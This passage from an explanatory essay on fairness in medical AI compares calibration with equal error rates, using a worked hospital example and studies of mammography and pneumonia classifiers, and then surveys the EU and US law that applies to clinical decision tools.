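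Hedden thinks calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and Corbett-Davies and Goel show why. A bank that wanted to refuse black applicants could base its risk scores on postcodes alone. If black and white residents of each postcode defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank would turn away creditworthy people in poor areas.

The same thing could happen in the hospital without ill will. Suppose a cheaper classifier detects only the most obvious cases in group B. It gives 20 patients a risk of 75% and the other 980 a risk of 8.7%, which is below the threshold, because 85 of those 980 are ill. The scores are perfectly calibrated and everyone faces the same threshold, but the classifier misses 85% of the ill patients in group B.

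So calibration has to come with a demand for accuracy. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, says that people can complain if a procedure exposes them to more risk of error than necessary, or if somebody chose it to make their group worse off. But it is unclear how much risk is necessary, since a hospital could always spend more on reading group B's scans. Once critics of equal error rates accept that the hospital owes group B some effort, they are close to sharing the concern that motivated Hardt and colleagues.

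### Whether anyone would prefer the other group

Long also argues directly against equal false positive rates and says that similar arguments apply to false negatives. In Long's example, a teacher grades papers from two sections of a course. In Section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in Section 2 the numbers are reversed. In each section, 80% of the teacher's Bs are correct.

| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
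|---|---|---|
| B grades given | 10 | 20 |
| Undeserved Bs | 2 | 4 |
| Papers deserving an A | 20 | 10 |
| False positive rate for a B | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A and got a B. He complains that his section made him four times as likely to suffer this mistake. Long thinks he has no case, because a B is wrong 20% of the time in either section and the teacher would have graded him the same way in Section 1. The general argument runs:

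1. A higher false positive rate gives the members of a group no reason to wish that they belonged to the other group.
2. If an inequality gives them no such reason, they have no complaint of unfairness based on it.
3. If nobody in the group has such a complaint, the inequality isn't enough to make the procedure unfair to them.
4. So unequal false positive rates aren't enough to make a procedure unfair to a group.

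The weak point is premise 1, which depends on how the teacher makes the B grades equally reliable. If a given paper would get the same grade in either section, the false positive rates can differ only because the A papers in Section 2 happened to look more like B papers. Moving Filbert would then change nothing, as Long says. But the teacher might mark down doubtful papers in Section 2 because that section has more weak students. The Bs could still be equally reliable, yet Filbert's paper might have received an A in Section 1, which would give him an excellent reason to wish he had been there.

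Medical classifiers can work in either way. The hospital's classifier uses only the scan, so a patient it missed in group B would also have been missed in group A with the same scan. The chest X-ray classifiers may be more like the teacher who looks at the section. If they lower their estimated probability of disease for patients who look young, they could miss an ill young patient whose lungs look the same as those of an older patient they would flag.

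Long could reply that the lower probability is accurate, and that raising it would cause false alarms for other young people. That is a reason to accept the classifier's decision, but premise 1 still fails, because the missed patient would have been better off if the classifier had mistaken them for someone older. Long's argument therefore works well for classifiers that ignore group membership, but much less well for those that use it, even correctly.

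Long also considers cases where being classed as high risk brings a benefit. Suppose a city gives money to defendants at high risk of rearrest. Black defendants in Broward County have a higher rearrest rate than white defendants, so equalising false positive rates would make it harder for them to get the money than for white defendants with the same risk. The medical equivalent is a scarce and pleasant treatment programme for people at high risk. Equalising false positive rates could keep some patients in the group with more disease out of the programme while admitting patients with the same risk from the other group.

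Long suspects that equal false positive rates seem fair because they resemble a fair lottery. If a caving trip must exclude 30 of 150 people who are all known to be short enough, men and women should have the same 20% chance of exclusion. But a classifier is used when we don't yet know which patients are healthy. It can equalise healthy patients' chances of a false alarm across groups only by treating people with the same apparent risk differently.

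### Unequal rates as evidence

On a more moderate view, a gap in error rates can be evidence of injustice without being unjust in itself. Hedden attributes a view of this kind to the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, 2020). If the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate differs between groups, the system's designers may have been more worried about missed cases in one group than in the other.

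In the hospital example, the ratios are 0.78 in group A and 0.82 in group B, so the test shows almost no difference, although group B's patients suffer far more errors of both kinds. That is correct if the question is whether the hospital weighed the errors differently for the two groups, since it used one threshold for both. The test can also indicate unequal treatment where there was none. In Hedden's rooms, the ratios are 3 and 1, although the predictor treated both rooms the same way.

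A gap in error rates is strong evidence of unfairness only if a fair classifier would rarely produce the same gap. Hardt and colleagues prove that error rates can't always settle whether a classifier is fair. They describe two lending scores, one that uses group membership itself and one that uses only a feature such as income that directly affects repayment. The predictions, outcomes and groups have the same statistical pattern in both cases, so any test based only on these must give the same result for both scores. They therefore say that equalized odds can't prove a classifier fair or unfair, and suggest using it to find problems that need a closer look.

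Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, ask what gaps we should expect from the best possible classifier, trained on unlimited and representative data. The answer depends on how the groups differ:

| Name | Difference between the groups | Does the best classifier's score guarantee equal error rates? |
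|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Risk factors are commoner in one group but have the same effect in both | No |
| Outcome shift | The same risk factors mean a higher risk in one group | No |
| Label shift | The disease is commoner in one group but looks the same in both | Only if the classifier ignores group membership |
| Presentation shift | The disease is equally common but looks different | No |

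An auditor should therefore usually expect a gap, even from an excellent model. To test whether a known difference between groups explains the gap, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match one group's mix of risk factors, diagnoses or predicted risks. They then compare the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group itself. If we reweight all 2,000 hospital patients to match the predicted risks in group B, the miss rate is exactly 25%, so the risk distribution explains the whole gap.

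The researchers also tried the method on US census data, where nobody knows the true causes. Differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the performance gaps between racial groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted public health insurance coverage. Adding race to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

Explaining a gap in error rates doesn't justify it, however. The classifier that misses 85% of disease cases in group B would pass the same test, because its scores are calibrated. Pfohl and colleagues warn that an auditor can't use reweighting to distinguish a badly fitted model from one that predicts as well as the data allow. If the dataset leaves out some kinds of patient, both the ordinary and reweighted comparisons can mislead unless the auditor knows how the omissions arose. Their whole analysis assumes that predicting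 well for every group is the right goal, which they say nobody should take for granted.

### Predictions and what people do with them

Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, and he allows that decisions based on fair predictions can be unjust. The philosopher Fabian Beigang develops this distinction, arguing that predictions and allocations raise different problems of fairness and need different criteria. In his view, predictions are unfair if they are systematically wrong about a group, while allocations are unfair if they distribute benefits and burdens unjustly, which can happen even when every prediction is sound.

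This division lets the hospital keep its accurate risk scores and look for a remedy elsewhere. Hedden compares the situation to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. A government could keep the charge as it is and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Similarly, the health system could leave the classifier unchanged and buy better scanners for group B. Hedden admits that such remedies may be politically impossible or outside the designers' control, in which case adjusting the algorithm may be the best option left.

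Narayanan (2025) argues in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* that the whole debate about making algorithms fair is misdirected, because an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. In the hospital, flagging an ill patient helps only if the patient gets the follow-up test. If a third of the flagged patients in group B never got an appointment, the hospital would find 50% of the disease in that group instead of 75%, and the classifier's confusion matrix would not show the difference.

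### Making groups equal by making results worse

The hospital has several ways to equalise its error rates with its existing scans. The last row shows what would happen if group B's scans became as informative as group A's.

| Policy | Missed in A | False alarms in A | Missed in B | False alarms in B | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 10 | 70 | 25 | 185 | 570 |
| Higher threshold for A | 25 | 25 | 25 | 185 | 660 |
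| More flags in B | 10 | 70 | 10 | 470 | 720 |
| Equalized odds | 25 | 185 | 25 | 185 | 820 |
| Better scans for B | 10 | 70 | 10 | 70 | 320 |

Raising the threshold for group A equalises the miss rates because the classifier then misses 15 more ill people in that group, and it helps nobody in group B. Philosophers call this levelling down. It is also the cheapest way to equalise the miss rates without better scans, so a developer told only to close the gap as cheaply as possible would choose it.

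To match group A's miss rate exactly, the hospital would have to flag 300 patients chosen at random from the 440 in group B with a 5% risk. This would find 15 more ill patients but cause 19 extra false alarms for each one, so by the hospital's own weighting group B would be worse off than before.

Equalized odds reduces performance the most of these policies because it requires both rates to match. The hospital can't diagnose group B as accurately as group A, so it has to diagnose group A less accurately by ignoring some clear signs of disease and flagging some healthy-looking patients at random. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that an equalized odds classifier must treat everyone as poorly as the group that is hardest to classify. In their test on US credit scores, a lender that gave reliable borrowers of every race the same chance of a loan kept 92.8% of its maximum profit, compared with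 80.2% under equalized odds.

Corbett-Davies and Goel consider results like these decisive against the criteria. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a revision of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) argue that the standard definitions typically lead to strongly Pareto dominated policies, meaning roughly that some other available policy would do better on everything the decision-maker cares about. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want equal underdiagnosis, but they also say it is unclear whether making a model worse for one group to achieve equality is ethically desirable. They don't expect equal accuracy in every group, since diagnosis may be harder at some ages.

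The best defence of levelling down is that it should be temporary, because it gives the hospital more reason to buy better scans for group B. Those scans would reduce the total cost by 250 under one threshold and by 500 under equalized odds. But this defence works better for banks than for hospitals. A lender that classifies people badly loses its own money. When a hospital deliberately ignores signs of disease in group A, the patients are harmed, and they can no more improve group B's scans than group B's patients can.

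Someone who values equality for its own sake could say that the levelled-down hospital is better in one respect and worse overall. That position is consistent, but it gives the hospital no reason to adopt the policy. A requirement to equalise error rates would be easier to defend if it set a minimum standard for every group and barred hospitals from complying by making any group's results worse.

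### Separate thresholds

Separate thresholds don't always involve levelling down, and critics of equal error rates accept some of them. Long thinks a threshold should reflect how bad each error is for the people concerned. If pretrial detention does more damage to black defendants and their communities, a higher threshold for detaining them may be fair and even obligatory. This argument depends on the difference in harm, so it would hold even if both groups had the same error rates.

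Patients in the hospital's group B might rarely see a doctor again, so a missed disease would stay hidden for longer. If a miss were 24 times as bad as a false alarm for them, their threshold should be 4%. The hospital would then flag everyone in group B with a risk of 5% or more and miss 3% of disease cases in that group, compared with 10% in group A. So thresholds based on harm needn't produce equal error rates, and in this example they would reverse the gap between the groups.

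Separate thresholds can also correct for faulty scores. Long imagines a score of 8 that means an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for black defendants. Detaining everyone who scores 8 would then hold black defendants to a stricter standard, although the rule looks neutral. A higher threshold for black defendants would hold both groups to the same standard of risk. Someone who objects to separate thresholds on principle would have to object to this correction too, unless the developers recalibrated the scores first.

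Separate thresholds are harder to justify when the risks are accurate and errors do equal harm in both groups. Two patients with the same chance of being ill would then get different care because of their group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues also object on practical grounds, because race and ethnicity have unclear boundaries and the same person may report them differently over time or in different circumstances. A patient's treatment could therefore depend on how they filled in a form.

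Using group membership to estimate risk is different from using it to set a threshold. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended about as often as men with a score of 5, so a score that ignored sex overstated the women's risk. *Designing equitable algorithms* describes a similar problem with diabetes. Estimates that leave out race are too low for Asian, Hispanic and Black patients and too high for white patients, and decisions based on them lead to poorer care in every group. The article adds that there may still be good reasons to leave race out, such as avoiding the suggestion that racial differences are biological.

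### Where the verdicts part

The table applies three tests to the hospital's options. Hellman's ratio divides the false positive rate by the false negative rate.

| Policy | Equal miss rates? | Same decision at the same predicted risk? | Hellman's ratio in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | No (10% and 25%) | Yes | 0.78 and 0.82 |
| Cheap classifier for B | No (10% and 85%) | Yes | 0.78 and 0.01 |
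| Higher threshold for A | Yes (25%) | No | 0.11 and 0.82 |
| More flags in B | Yes (10%) | No | 0.78 and 5.2 |
| Better scans for B | Yes (10%) | Yes | 0.78 and 0.78 |

The positions differ most on the original classifier (top row). Defenders of equal detection consider it unfair to group B. Hedden and Long consider it fair, at least as a way of predicting disease and acting on the prediction, and Hellman's ratio gives no reason to suspect unfairness. All of them would reject the cheap classifier, but Hedden and Long would have to appeal to the information it ignores, because calibration and a single threshold don't rule it out.

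None of these tests can show whether anyone is to blame for group B's unclear scans. The confusion matrices would be the same whether the disease produced fainter shadows in older lungs or the hospital had put its good scanners in the district where group A lives.

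## Harms of missed and false diagnoses, and what the law asks

The hospital that scanned groups A and B counted a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio was an assumption, and both the threshold and the comparison between policies depended on it. Researchers in clinical AI usually assume that a missed diagnosis is worse than a false one. Whether they are right depends on what happens to patients after they get the result.

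### The argument from triage

The premise is most convincing when a hospital uses a classifier for triage, which is the use that worried Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues:

1. A classifier decides which X-rays a radiologist reads first, or reads at all.
2. If it wrongly flags a healthy patient, the radiologist looks at the image and corrects the mistake.
3. If it wrongly clears an ill patient, the patient waits longer or goes home, and nobody looks for the mistake.
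4. So a miss does more harm than a false alarm.

Step 3 partly holds even where radiologists read every image. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, researchers changed the AI result to "normal" for four patients with confirmed disease. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cases without AI, and between 21% and 33% when they saw the false result, depending on how the experiment presented it. Four cases are too few for a precise figure, but the increase was significant in every version of the experiment.

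Step 2 is more doubtful. It assumes that a better test exists, that someone carries it out promptly, that it does little harm, and that a negative result removes the diagnosis. Breast screening meets most of these conditions. Suspected pneumonia meets fewer, and a psychiatric diagnosis may meet none.

### Biopsies after breast screening

A woman with a suspicious mammogram has more imaging and sometimes a biopsy, which usually settles whether she has cancer. Many healthy women go through this because cancer is rare among those screened. According to *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*, slightly under 90% of the mammograms with the highest 5% of AI scores don't show cancer.

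A false alarm can also make the next one more likely. After a biopsy, doctors often leave a small metal clip in the breast to mark the spot. In *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026) examined 24,427 screening mammograms that an AI tool had sorted into low, intermediate and elevated risk. In the table, an elevated score counts as a positive result.

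| Women | Mammograms | False positive rate | Positive results with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No breast surgery or clip | 19,287 | 2.7% | 13.6% |
| Earlier breast surgery | 2,647 | 5.9% | 5.5% |
| Clip but no surgery | 2,493 | 6.2% | 4.9% |

Cancer was about equally common in all three groups, but women with a clip and no surgery were more than twice as likely to be flagged. Most of them had presumably already had a biopsy that found no cancer.

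The difference grows over a lifetime, because effective screening takes many examinations over several decades (AuntMinnie, *DBT leads to fewer false-positive results than mammography*). If the results of each screen were independent, 24% of women without a clip and 47% of women with one would have at least one falsely elevated score in ten screens. Both figures are probably too high, since the AI is likely to flag the same women repeatedly. An elevated score didn't automatically lead to a biopsy here, because the radiologist made the final decision.

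Ambinder and colleagues report that the AI found cancer about equally well in all three groups, detecting 90% to 92% of cancers when intermediate scores also count as positive. But the surgery group had only 21 cancers and the clip group only 20, so the study could easily have missed a real drop in sensitivity.

### Race, age and breast density

Nguyen, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Patient Characteristics Impact Performance of AI Algorithm*, ran a commercial algorithm on mammograms from 4,855 women who remained free of breast cancer for two years, so every flag was a false alarm. The algorithm flagged about 17% of the women (AJMC, 2024). The odds of a false alarm were 1.5 times as high for Black women as for white women, and 0.7 times as high for Asian women. If 17% of white women had a false alarm, about 24% of Black women and 13% of Asian women would have had one. Women aged 71 to 80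 had 1.9 times the odds of women aged 51 to 60.

The algorithm also gave a second score for the risk of cancer within a year. With that score, women with extremely dense breasts had 2.8 times the odds of a false positive compared with women whose breasts were mostly fat, although the interval is wide, from 1.3 to 5.8.

The study's sample included no cancers, so it couldn't measure how often the algorithm misses them. We therefore can't tell whether the algorithm is less accurate for Black women or just gives them higher scores, in which case it would also miss fewer of their cancers. The age gap may be partly legitimate. Breast cancer becomes more common with age, so even an accurate score would flag more healthy older women. This doesn't explain the racial gap well, because breast cancer is no more common in Black American women than in white ones.

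Breast density may explain some racial gaps. In *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a different mammography model was 1.9 times as likely to give a false positive for dense breasts and 2.5 times as likely for extremely dense ones. Race and age no longer significantly predicted false positives once the researchers adjusted for other characteristics.

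Dense tissue is hard for people to read as well. These false positive rates follow from the specificities in *Screening mammography performance according to breast density*:

| Breast density | AI | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Not dense | 3.9% | 13.5% |
| Heterogeneously dense | 6.4% | 22.1% |

The gap between the two groups is much smaller for the AI than for the radiologists, and women in both groups would get fewer false alarms from the AI. But the AI may miss more cancers. In heterogeneously dense breasts, it found 64% of cancers and the radiologists found 76%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

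In the largest of these studies, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's system on mammograms from 115,973 women in the UK's National Health Service and found no systematic demographic disparities. Their main subgroup test compared the AI with the first human reader within each group, so an AI could pass it while giving one group many more false alarms than another if human readers did the same.

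They also compared calibration between groups and found that the AI somewhat overestimated risk for Asian women and for women aged 50 to 59, mostly at thresholds that the screening services wouldn't use. The algorithm in Nguyen and colleagues' study flagged Asian women less often than white women, so a hospital can't assume that one product's gaps will appear in another, although "Asian" also covers different populations in the two countries. Google's system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one newer machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older model from the same manufacturer.

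### Antibiotics and the pneumonia model

A false diagnosis of pneumonia is harder to correct than a false alarm in breast screening, because doctors often start treatment before they are certain. The patient may get unnecessary antibiotics, further scans or a hospital stay. Antibiotics also promote resistant bacteria, which harms other people.

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, trained a pneumonia classifier on a public collection in which 57% of the training images came from men. Their test set had 250 X-rays with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex, and they used one threshold for everyone. They then retrained the classifier to reduce differences between the sexes. Each training batch contained equal numbers of men and women with and without pneumonia. A second part of the network predicted the patient's sex, so that training could suppress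 the image features that revealed it.

| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detected (of 250) | 200 | 201 | 205 | 215 |
| False alarms (of 250) | 73 | 69 | 55 | 63 |

The gap in false alarms shrank from 18 to 6, but two thirds of that improvement came from eight extra false alarms among men. The gap in detected cases grew from 5 to 14. AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes* reports the same trade-off, though its headline mentions only the improvement.

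For men, the change looks much like lowering the threshold, because the classifier caught more pneumonia and raised more false alarms while its AUC barely changed (from 0.882 to 0.878). For women, missed cases and false alarms both fell slightly.

These numbers are small. The original gap in false positive rates was 7 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 15. After retraining, the intervals for both gaps included zero. Haupt and colleagues give no interval for the change in either gap, so the evidence that retraining widened the sensitivity gap is weak.

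The researchers also measured which parts of the image influenced the classifier. Less of the influence came from inside the lungs in women's images than in men's, and the share was lowest in women's false alarms. Breast tissue or the edges of the image may have misled the classifier, but the researchers warn that their method locates influences only roughly, and they didn't test this explanation by masking those regions.

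### Schizophrenia diagnoses in Black patients

In the United States, Black people are about 2.4 times as likely as white people to be diagnosed with schizophrenia, according to a meta-analysis by Olbert and colleagues that *The weaponization of medicine* discusses. *Examining racial disparity in psychotic disorders related ambulatory care visits* found a similar pattern in 1,155 visits to doctors' offices between 2010 and 2015. Black patients made up 24% of visits for schizophrenia and 26% for unspecified psychosis, well above their share of the population.

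The ratio between two groups' diagnosis rates doesn't show how many diagnoses are false. Suppose doctors diagnose schizophrenia in 1% of white people, all correctly and with no cases missed, and in 2.4% of Black people. If the illness is equally common in both groups, at least 58% of the diagnoses in Black people are wrong. If it is 2.4 times as common in Black people, all of them could be right.

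Structured interviews, in which every patient gets the same questions, ought to help distinguish these possibilities. Olbert and colleagues found that the gap was not significantly smaller in studies that used them, although the analysis may have missed a small effect. Much of the gap may reflect real differences in illness, perhaps caused by worse living conditions. Or the interviews may be open to the same bias as clinicians' diagnoses, since someone still has to judge whether a patient's mistrust is a delusion or a reasonable response to experience. *The weaponization of medicine* favours the second explanation and points out that nobody knows whether the interviews in those studies took account of patients' culture.

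The triage argument fails here because the same patient can suffer both errors, so it makes no sense to ask which is worse. *Racial differences in the major clinical symptom domains of bipolar disorder* suggests that doctors may underdiagnose bipolar disorder in Black patients by attributing its symptoms to schizophrenia. This misdiagnosis is a false positive for schizophrenia and a false negative for bipolar disorder, and it can lead to the wrong and possibly harmful treatment.

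Psychiatry also has no equivalent of a biopsy that could show a diagnosis was wrong. The next psychiatrist reads the diagnosis in the notes and may interpret new symptoms in light of it. A classifier trained and audited on such notes could repeat these errors without the audit detecting them.

### The same gap under different uses

The consequences of an error depend on what the hospital does with the result, so the same gap in error rates between groups can be serious in one setting and minor in another.

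| Use of the result | After a miss | After a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Care comes late or not at all | A clinician looks sooner than necessary |
| Screening | The disease grows until symptoms or the next screen | More tests, sometimes a biopsy |
| Confirmation before treatment | Doctors look for another cause, or stop looking | Unnecessary treatment |
| Access to support | The person gets no help | Someone gets help they didn't need, perhaps ahead of someone who did |

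Haupt and colleagues make this point about their two classifiers, suggesting that sensitivity may matter more in triage and false alarms more where an alert can trigger antibiotics or an admission. If a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, and the harm of one false alarm is the unit, their test-set counts imply that errors did 5r + 18 more harm to women than to men before retraining and 14r + 6 more afterwards. Anyone who considers a miss more than 1.33 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore conclude that retraining widened the gap in harm.

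Half of the test patients had pneumonia, a far higher share than in most clinics. If 10% had it, false alarms would make up more of the total, and retraining would narrow the gap in harm unless a miss were over 12 times as bad as a false alarm. So two hospitals could apply the same fairness test to the same pair of classifiers and reasonably choose different ones.

In both hospitals, the retrained classifier is slightly better for women, with fewer misses and fewer false alarms. If the gap in harm widens, it is only because men gain more. A hospital that rejected the new classifier because of a wider gap would be levelling down, since both women and men would be worse off without it.

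The last row of the table reverses the usual view of a diagnosis as bad news. A diagnosis of autism can open the way to therapy, help at school or financial support, and families sometimes wait a long time for one. The autism algorithm's threshold of 0.75 treats a false diagnosis as three times as bad as a miss. That may suit a clinician who wants to be certain before telling the parents. It is hard to defend as a rule for who gets therapy, unless places are so scarce that each false diagnosis keeps an autistic child out. (The algorithm's "needs further evaluation" category softens the problem if the evaluation happens soon.)

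Equal opportunity fits this case better than most medical ones because Hardt and colleagues designed it for outcomes that people want. If the algorithm misses more autistic children in one group, that group's autistic children have less access to something they are entitled to. With schizophrenia, a group is more likely to complain about false positives, even though a correct diagnosis also brings access to treatment.

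### Who should set the exchange rate

The manufacturer often decides how many false alarms a detected case is worth, because it supplies the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues tested their algorithm at the vendor's thresholds, as did Ambinder and colleagues. A vendor doesn't know how long local patients wait for a biopsy, and it may not know which patients the hospital will test. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* set the thresholds of three AI systems using only women aged 40 to 49, then applied them to the whole screening population. The systems found 19% to 36% more cancers, but false positives rose by 130% to 232%.

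Hospitals can adjust the threshold locally, as Kelly and colleagues did when they ran Google's system silently at two London screening services. In the first two weeks it would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The team raised the threshold to aim for a target recall rate, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Such a target keeps the workload manageable, but it isn't set by weighing a missed cancer against an unnecessary appointment, and the relative weight it implies for these two errors changes whenever the mix of patients changes.

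A national screening programme or professional body seems a better choice than either to set the default. It can see the consequences of both errors across many hospitals and ask patients what they think of them. Individual patients should still have some say, since one person may accept several needless biopsies to avoid a late diagnosis and another may not. A doctor can act on that preference only if the software reports a calibrated probability instead of just a yes or no. But the patient's preference can't be the only consideration, because other people are also harmed when unneeded antibiotics increase resistance or unnecessary appointments lengthen the queue.

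Separate thresholds can correct a faulty score without changing the exchange rate, as in Long's rearrest example. In Ambinder and colleagues' study, an elevated score meant a lower chance of cancer for women with clips than for women without them. A hospital that referred every woman above the same *risk* would therefore need a higher score threshold for women with clips.

Weighing missed against false diagnoses differently for different groups of patients is justified only if the errors harm those groups differently. For example, a frail patient of 85 may gain little from early detection of a slow-growing tumour and be harmed more by the biopsy. Age is only a rough guide to frailty, so assessing frailty directly is better where possible. Race is an even worse guide to how much an error will harm a particular patient. If a false diagnosis of schizophrenia does more damage to Black patients,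 a stricter threshold for them would also delay treatment for those who have the condition. A second assessment before the diagnosis enters the record would protect patients from false labels without that delay, and a hospital could offer it to everyone.

Decision curves drawn separately for each group can help. *Performance of a Screening Mammography AI Algorithm Repurposed for Symptomatic Mammography* plots them for dense and non-dense breasts. But the sample had only 15 breasts with cancer, and the curves are too jagged to justify separate thresholds.

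### European law

EU law prohibits both direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably on a protected ground such as race, and indirect discrimination, which matters more for classifiers because few of them apply an explicit rule about race or sex. Grazioso and colleagues describe the test for indirect discrimination, which for a hospital works roughly like this:

1. An apparently neutral practice, such as a single threshold, would put people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage.
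2. If a claimant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the hospital has to prove that it hasn't discriminated.
3. The practice is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

The word "would" means that nobody needs to have been harmed yet, so an audit before deployment can provide evidence. A statistical gap may be enough to shift the burden of proof, but it doesn't establish discrimination. Courts decide case by case whether a disadvantage is "particular".

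Both sides of the dispute over equal error rates can use this test. A claimant can cite a higher miss rate to show disadvantage, and the hospital can answer that the gap comes from applying one threshold to accurate risk estimates. The hospital must also show that its practice is necessary, which is difficult if an equally accurate classifier has a smaller gap. Haupt and colleagues' two classifiers come close to this situation, with AUCs of 0.859 and 0.864. But retraining reduced one gap and may have widened the other, so a woman could challenge the first classifier over false alarms and the second over missed cases.

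Only one of the three directives that Grazioso and colleagues cite, the one on race and ethnic origin, extends to health care. The other two deal with employment. A hospital classifier that misses more disease in young patients would therefore fall outside all three, although national law may still apply.

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone brings a claim. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for possible biases and take appropriate measures. As Grazioso and colleagues point out, the Act doesn't specify how to measure bias, leaving the choice to providers, standards bodies and the interpretation of discrimination law. A provider of the retrained pneumonia classifier could therefore report the smaller gap in false alarms as its measure of bias and present retraining as a success. The Act also doesn't require hospitals to audit every system by sex, according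 to AuntMinnieEurope.

These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency patient triage and decisions about eligibility for public benefits. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives a later date, 2 August 2028, for the other high-risk systems, including AI in medical devices.

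### United States law

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of a 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools". Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* explains that the definition covers diagnostic software, calculators and risk scores, and Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* notes that it includes paper flowcharts for triage. The definition would also cover a language model whose referrals changed with the patient's stated identity.

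The provision prohibits discrimination through these tools. Since 1 May 2025, the date given in McDermott Will & Emery's *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use a protected characteristic as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The duty to identify such tools arguably doesn't cover a chest X-ray classifier that receives only the image, even if it can infer the patient's age and race, but the general prohibition still applies. Neither the prohibition nor the newer duties specify how to measure error or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

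The provision was still in force in mid-2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule to the extent that they covered gender identity, but § 92.210 isn't among the affected provisions listed in the Federal Register notice of the decision (2026). The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced at the same time as the notice that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections on race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex discrimination.

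It is uncertain how vigorously HHS will enforce the rule. Before the compliance date, the American College of Radiology warned in *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* that a reorganisation at HHS, changed priorities and the removal of online guidance had made the department's intentions unclear. In April 2025 an executive order told federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules, which treat a neutral practice as discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even unintended ones. HHS then issued a final rule in 2026 that removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, the main civil rights law on race in federally funded programmes (KFF, *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026).

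Section 1557 has its own regulations but incorporates Title VI's ban on race discrimination, so the effect on § 92.210 is uncertain. An unintended racial gap in error rates is the kind of evidence that a disparate-impact claim would rely on. If such claims aren't available, a complainant might have to prove that the hospital intended to treat patients differently, which a confusion matrix can't show.

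The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the manufacturers. It reviews software that analyses medical images, but US law exempts some tools that only advise doctors using other kinds of information, so the agency may never review a language model that reads case notes. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report performance in relevant subgroups, but FDA guidance is not binding, even when final. Nguyen said in RSNA's *Age, Race Impact AI Performance on Digital Mammograms* (2024) that the FDA did not require diverse datasets for validation, and advised hospitals to ask vendors about the age and ethnicity of the patients in their training data before buying.
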